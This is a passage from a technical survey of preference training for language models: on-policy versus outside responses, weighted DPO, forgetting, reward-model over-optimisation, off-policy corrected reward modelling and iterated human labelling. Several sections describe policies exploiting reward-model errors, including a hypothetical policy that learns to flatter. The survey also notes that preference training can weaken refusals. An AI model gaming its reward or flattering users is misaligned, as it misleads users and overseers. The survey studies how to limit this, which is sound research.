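In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) conclude that the source of the responses matters more than their quality. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on 20,000 prompts in English and six translations. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the best response over one that scored about two standard deviations below the mean. As a test, they repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

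The table gives the change in EuroLLM's average score on EuroEval, a set of mostly structured language tasks, after joint training on all seven languages:

| Language | Own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The switch roughly halved an already small mean gain, from 0.4 to 0.2 points. The drop was larger in some runs on a single language. In Italian, a gain of 3.6 points became a loss of 0.5.

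The test doesn't separate the effect of the responses' source from the effect of their quality. The outside model, aya-3B, had a third as many parameters as EuroLLM and scored lower on the tasks in every language. It also generated its responses at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, so its 64 responses to a prompt were probably more alike and offered less contrast. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect appears whichever model supplies the outside data, but they tested only aya-3B's responses on EuroLLM, not the reverse. A better test would match the two sets of responses for reward and variety.

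Zephyr provides a somewhat better comparison. After its first round on UltraFeedback, its length-adjusted win rate was 20.8 per cent, still below Llama-3's 24.6. In the next round, the version trained on Zephyr's own responses gained 12.5 points, while the version trained on Llama-3's gained 8.6. This suggests that the source of the responses matters apart from their quality. Without the adjustment for length, however, both versions finished with win rates of about 37 per cent.

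### Weighting outside pairs

Developers can also keep the outside pairs and give more weight to those that the current model might have written. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, call this weighted preference optimisation. Its derivation begins with a thought experiment. Pick a prompt from the dataset and let the current model write two responses. If that exact pair is in the dataset, keep it with its label; otherwise, discard it. After many repetitions, each stored pair turns up in proportion to the probability that the model writes both responses. The experiment would take forever, but multiplying each pair's DPO loss by

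$$w=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

has the same effect. The algorithm treats $w$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

A full importance weight would also divide by the probability that the source wrote the two responses. Omitting this division is correct only if the source was equally likely to supply every pair. Suppose the learner writes pair $P$ with probability 0.3 and pair $Q$ with probability 0.1, and the dataset contains 90 copies of $P$ and 10 of $Q$. On-policy data would contain three times as many copies of $P$ as of $Q$. The WPO weights give a ratio of $90\times0.3$ to $10\times0.1$, or 27 to 1, because $P$ is also nine times as common as $Q$ in the dataset. Dividing by the source's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 restores the ratio to 3 to 1. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that WPO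 isn't a correct off-policy correction, although WPO consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments.

With real text, each pair usually appears once, in which case the weights match the thought experiment. But the version of UltraFeedback used in the tests has about one pair per prompt, so the weights can't change the balance between pairs for the same prompt. They only make some prompts count more than others, whereas on-policy training would treat all prompts equally.

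The weights used in practice move further from the derivation. The probability of a long response is tiny, so Zhou and colleagues take the geometric mean over its $T$ tokens and adjust for how confident the model is at each position:

$$w(y)=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that position. A response typical of the model therefore gets a weight near 1, even on prompts where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The weight is best understood as a reasonably good measure of how typical the text is of the model's output. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral model had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.4 per cent with WPO, compared with 20.6 per cent with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 33.8 per cent with WPO and 28.2 per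 cent with DPO.

How likely the model is to write a response matters more for the rejected response than for the preferred one. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response's probability under the model worked about as well as the full method, but weighting them only by the preferred response's probability was usually worse than plain DPO. One explanation is that lowering the probability of a mistake the model never makes achieves little. The result also fits the case for outside data, since a good answer may be most useful when the model wouldn't have written it.

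Zhou and colleagues also found that Mistral did slightly better with outside data alone and Llama-3 with its own, much as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Both models did best with a combination of five of their own responses and one from GPT-4 Turbo for each prompt. With WPO, this combination brought Llama-3 to 45.8 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the training pairs and judged the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward its own style.

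### What the model forgets

Training on outside responses can damage a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by fine-tuning on outside answers or with GRPO, using a reward for success and no KL penalty. They used six other benchmarks to measure what the model had lost. Across dozens of settings, GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only when older abilities got worse. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with large losses.

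Unlike fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own responses and makes bad ones less likely. The researchers tested these two differences separately on the science task. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, a contrastive loss applied to fixed outside pairs, makes wrong answers less likely but caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning. The source of the responses therefore explained the difference in forgetting.

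#### Distance from the starting model

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

It explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image task. The size of the change in the model's parameters explained much less.

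A small example shows why a model's own responses tend to keep this distance low. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer $a$ with probability 0.6 and right answers $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping only its correct responses raises the probability of $b$ to 0.75 and $c$ to 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest distribution to the original that is always correct. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.92, compared with 2.30 for a model that imitates an outside source that always answers $c$, which is also correct. These figures and the proof average over the new distribution, whereas the empirical predictor averages over the starting model's distribution, so the theory supports the finding without fully deriving it.

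Training on outside data needn't cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if the data are close to what the model would write. In the image task, where a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, the researchers could calculate the correct labelling closest to the starting network. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a language model on responses from a model already trained by reinforcement learning preserved old skills just as well as reinforcement learning did.

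#### Fresh responses and old ones

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own responses still caused severe forgetting when all of them came from the starting model. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting, as did fine-tuning on responses collected during a reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning, which generates new responses at every step, caused the least forgetting. REINFORCE could be as robust to forgetting as GRPO.

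Zhang and colleagues saw similar damage when they fine-tuned aya-3B on the highest-scoring of its own responses. The model's EuroEval scores fell in all seven languages, by as much as 10.6 points in Italian. DPO on pairs of the model's own responses changed no language's score by more than 0.6 points, but it used a learning rate one-fortieth as high, so the drops can't be attributed to the loss function alone.

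Lambert relates the result in *Retaining by Doing* to the two directions of KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimises a divergence averaged over the training data, so a response that is very unlikely under the model creates a large loss and changes the model a lot. Reinforcement learning corresponds to an average over the model's own responses, so text that the model never writes has no effect. This explains why unfamiliar outside responses are disruptive, but it doesn't by itself explain why refreshing the data helps, since fine-tuning uses the same loss on fresh and old responses. Refreshing probably helps because repeated passes over a fixed set raise the probability of those particular texts far above their probability in the filtered distribution from the example.

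None of this guarantees that a model keeps its safety training. Shenfeld and colleagues used six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but none tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Razin and colleagues found that even DPO on a model's own refusals can make it refuse less. A developer who wants to preserve refusals has to test them directly, wherever the training responses come from.

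## Reward models trained on an earlier model's responses

RLHF is only partly on-policy even when the current policy generates the responses, because the reward model that scores them was trained on older comparisons, typically between responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike anything in those comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning then amplifies any errors it makes, because a response that the reward model scores too highly gets a positive advantage and becomes more common.

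### Measuring over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means training against an imperfect score until real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as did the experiments on asynchronous RLHF and offline training described earlier. The gold model, with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and then trained a policy against a proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

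With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and falls back to its starting level at about 55.

The two constants correspond roughly to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise normally distributed with the same variance. A response with a proxy score one point higher is then better by half a point on average. Such noise reduces the gain in quality but never makes quality fall, so it can explain a low $\alpha$ but not the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of $\beta$, to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data,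 the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Larger proxies and more labels reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Policy size mattered less, as the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the policy had 1.2 billion or six billion parameters.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from DPO and similar losses when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

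### Why more old comparisons may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited comparisons from the old model may not produce the best reward model for the current policy. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model parameters that best fit comparisons between the old model's responses, and $\theta^*$ those that best fit comparisons between the current policy's. More old data brings training closer to $\theta^\circ$, which can differ from $\theta^*$ if no available reward model matches human judgement exactly, because the best fit then depends on which responses are common.

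Suppose that responses have 100, 200 or 300 words, that people like the middle length best, and that the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per 100 words:

| Words | True reward | Old model's share | Current policy's share | Score fitted to old pairs | Score fitted to current pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
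| 300 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The old model rarely writes responses as long as 300 words, and the longer responses in its data are usually better. A reward model trained on that data gives longer responses higher scores, so the current policy has learned to write them. The policy's average score has risen from 0.21 to 0.48, but its average true reward is still 0.4. A reward model trained on the current policy's responses would now favour shorter ones.

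If the reward model can instead give each length its own score, the scores 0, 1 and 0 fit both sets of pairs perfectly. $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ are then equivalent, and training on enough old comparisons will find them. The change of policy still matters with limited data, because responses that the old model rarely wrote have few labels, but the resulting error disappears as the dataset grows.

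Real reward models are far more flexible than the one in the table, and how closely they can fit people's preferences is an empirical question. But making a model larger can't remove every mismatch. If people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, a model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce all three preferences.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy applies importance weights to the reward model's training data. Assuming that a person's choice between two responses doesn't depend on who wrote them, the weight of a pair is the product of two probability ratios:

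$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the old model. In the example, a pair with 100 and 200 words gets a weight of 0.2, and a pair with 200 and 300 words gets a weight of 5. The weights reduce the first kind's share of the data from 40 to 8 per cent and raise the second's from 8 to 40 per cent, matching their shares in pairs from the current policy. Refitting changes the score from $+0.34$ to $-0.34$ per 100 words without any new labels.

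The full method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), works as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from the preference labels as usual.
2. The policy trains with PPO on 100,000 responses.
3. The system computes a weight for every old pair and trains a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. The current policy becomes the reference for the KL penalty, the critic starts again from scratch, and training continues from step 2.

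In theory the reward model should be refitted after every policy update, but that would take far too much compute.

#### Where the correction is weakest

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the reweighted reward model can be than the best available one, measured on the current policy's pairs:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak R_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

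$N$ is the number of labelled pairs, $W$ the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one pair. $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random noise, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Both terms are proportional to $W$ and shrink as $N$ grows, usually in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. At that rate, if $W$ doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many labels.

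The largest weights belong to pairs that the current policy is much more likely to write than the old model was. In the example, a pair of 300-word responses has a weight of 25, so the guarantee requires 625 times as many labels as it would without reweighting. The weights grow much faster with real text. If every token in two 50-token summaries becomes 10 per cent more likely, the weight of the pair is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the policy has changed most, which is also where the old reward model is least reliable.

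The bound describes the worst case, but the effective sample size shows a similar loss. In the example, it would be 34 per cent of the data if each response were weighted separately. Weighting pairs squares this share, leaving 12 per cent.

Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights to control the noise. In the language experiments, they cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. No weight then exceeds 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. They liken this to taking the geometric mean over tokens, but the geometric mean for a 106-token response would use a power of about 0.009. The reward model therefore trains on nearly equal weights, which removes most of the noise and probably most of the correction.

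### Results on summaries and chat

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and a version of AlpacaFarm, a set of chat instructions, with answers of at most 106 tokens. An eight-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. These are win rates against reference answers, in per cent:

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | DPO | PPO | OCRM, one refit | OCRM, two refits |
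|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 (GRPO) | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

OCRM with two refits beat PPO or GRPO in every comparison, by 9 to 28 points on summaries but only about 3 on chat. The largest gain, on Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to an unusually poor PPO run. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the judgements for a Pythia 1B model, the win rate on summaries was 57.0 per cent with PPO and 70.4 per cent with two refits. No people judged the outputs.

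The reweighting may have contributed little. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO scored 59.6 per cent and OCRM with one refit scored 68.6. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the KL reference to the current policy gave 67.5, which accounts for 7.9 of OCRM's 9-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the variation between runs in the main experiment. Stronger weights, with powers of up to 0.03, didn't consistently improve the results. The most direct test would be to refit the reward model with equal weights, but the published ablations don't include such a run.

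The clearest support for true reweighting comes from a toy task in which the policy chose a point on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. With unflattened weights, OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three rounds, while the true reward under PPO rose and then fell. A reward model that small cannot fit the reward accurately everywhere, so the theory applies directly.

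OCRM takes fewer resources than collecting new labels. Refitting the reward model twice lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes, and PPO still took up most of that time. The method requires the old model's probabilities for every labelled response, so it can't use comparisons from an unknown source. It improved on PPO even with fewer labels, but with very few labels, DPO did better than both.

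### New labels on the current model's responses

The direct remedy is to periodically pause training, have people compare the current model's responses, and train a new reward model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by applying their formula to $k$ rounds that each cover a distance of $d/k$, which raises the final gold score by $\beta\,d\log k$ over a single round. With the constants used earlier, a single round that ends at a KL divergence of 55 gains nothing, while four rounds covering the same total $d$ gain 5.1, almost four times the most a single round can gain. This estimate optimistically assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the first.

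Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes adding new comparisons to the existing ones and using the combined data to train new reward models and policies. The researchers hoped to get more examples of very good responses, which the earlier reward models had learned little about. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. The researchers repeated this process roughly weekly, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

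For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the models improved, annotators more often found the two responses almost equally good, so each later label contained less information. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training the reward model on all the preference data available at the time but using only the latest batches for DPO. That division makes sense because old comparisons still provide information about people's preferences, but using them in DPO directly changes the probabilities of responses that the policy may no longer write.

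#### When old labels still help

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of handling labels from earlier rounds in a four-round experiment. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled response pairs for 1,000 instructions in each round. Training the reward model on all labels so far worked best. A sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round's labels, did worse, and the newest labels alone did slightly worse still. Old labels therefore helped mainly by making the dataset larger, but they also helped slightly when its size was fixed.

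Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, first-round policies had negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies still had positive scores whichever labels the reward model was trained on. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was also safer than continuing from the latest policy, because a policy that had exploited one reward model rarely recovered under the next. OCRM continues from the latest policy and still improves. The KL penalty may explain the difference, since its coefficient was 0.0001 in Wolf and colleagues' runs and at least 0.05 in OCRM's. These coefficients may not be directly comparable, because the two sets of reward models may use different scales, but a stronger penalty would leave the policy less degraded at the start of the next round.

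#### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used rounds of human labels to train its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. Annotators compared replies either in stored conversations or while chatting with the character themselves. After each release, Meta collected new data from the deployed model, trained reward models and used them to train the next version. In week-long controlled tests, seven of the eight versions released from the public launch onwards raised user engagement over the baseline. The tests don't isolate the effect of the fresh labels, because each new version also had new fine-tuning data.

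Meta also took precautions against policies that exploit the reward model. It filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on such features. It judged candidate models with both the reward model used in training and a second kind that compares two responses directly.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind have removed almost all the delay, though only in simulation. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), they trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated its reward model after every batch of 64 prompts, using choices between the current policy's responses. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy matched one whose reward model had learned from 200,000 choices between the starting model's responses.

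Fresh comparisons account for only part of that tenfold saving. The algorithm also uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to select which responses to compare, and it adds a small positive constant to every training signal. Online training eventually collapsed without this constant. The projected thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices instantly, but human labels usually arrive over weeks. The comparison therefore includes a more realistic version that collects 25,600 choices at a time, then retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far. Earlier work had found that such updates help more when they are frequent, but each one requires another full training run. Theory doesn't yet settle how many labels to collect. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*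 (2026) gives an error bound in which comparisons closer to the current policy can reduce the error from mismatch. It also offers guidance on dividing a budget between prompts and responses, but no explicit rule for the number of preference labels.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

Developers can also use unlabelled responses from the current policy, which require only compute to generate. Reward Learning on Policy, a 2024 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe and test, either uses these responses to improve the reward model's internal representation of text or creates artificial labels for them. In the second version, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, the method labels a response from it as preferred over a response from a different group.

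This treats the policy's most common answer as its best one, which is often reasonable for factual questions. But if the policy has learned to flatter because the reward model overrates flattery, the largest group may well consist of flattering answers, and the new labels would reinforce the error. Ackermann and colleagues tested the artificial labels with their own implementation because they found no public code. The labels gave a higher win rate than PPO in one of four settings and a lower one in the other three.

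*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which adapts a reward model's internal representations using labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled text from another. DIAL adds two outputs to a language model. One learns to predict preferences on the labelled comparisons. The other, a critic unrelated to the one in PPO, learns to tell text from the two sources apart, while the language model learns representations that make this difficult. This is meant to make the preference predictor rely on features that both sources share.

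Wu and Choudhury show that the error on the unlabelled text is at most the error on the labelled text plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They tested transfer between languages, between clean and noisy text, from a few examples to a full dataset, and from short arguments to long essays. In transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent, and accuracy was often close to that of a reward model trained on labels in the target language. On essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while a reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

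None of those tests involved a policy whose responses had shifted away from its reward model's training data. DIAL could treat the old responses as the labelled text and the current ones as the unlabelled text, but hiding the difference between them may be harmful. Translation mostly preserves an answer's quality, whereas a policy that exploits a reward model changes its responses in ways that people may dislike. If the representation hid those changes, the reward model could not penalise them.

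### Limiting the distance

The cheapest option is to keep the policy close to the responses that people judged, since this requires no new labels. The usual method is a KL penalty towards the reference model, which Lambert describes as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. The penalty may prevent the policy from reaching better responses further from the reference model. It also treats all changes alike, so it restrains a useful new style as much as a trick that exploits the reward model.

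Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does more than early stopping would. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the settings. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at the same KL divergence. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, tuning the penalty improved PPO's gold score, but it remained below OCRM's.

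How far a policy can usefully move depends on how many labels the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat RLHF as choosing from a pool of responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ random draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average gain can't exceed

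$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Diverging further can't raise the limit set by the labels, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that limit by only 37 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to four billion parameters. They used the proxy to select among or reweight up to 8,192 responses per prompt, without training a policy. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fitted much better than $\sqrt M$, though for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted about equally well. All the compared responses came from one fixed model, so the limit applies to a single round of labelling and doesn't rule out larger gains when people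 judge the responses of a policy that has already improved.
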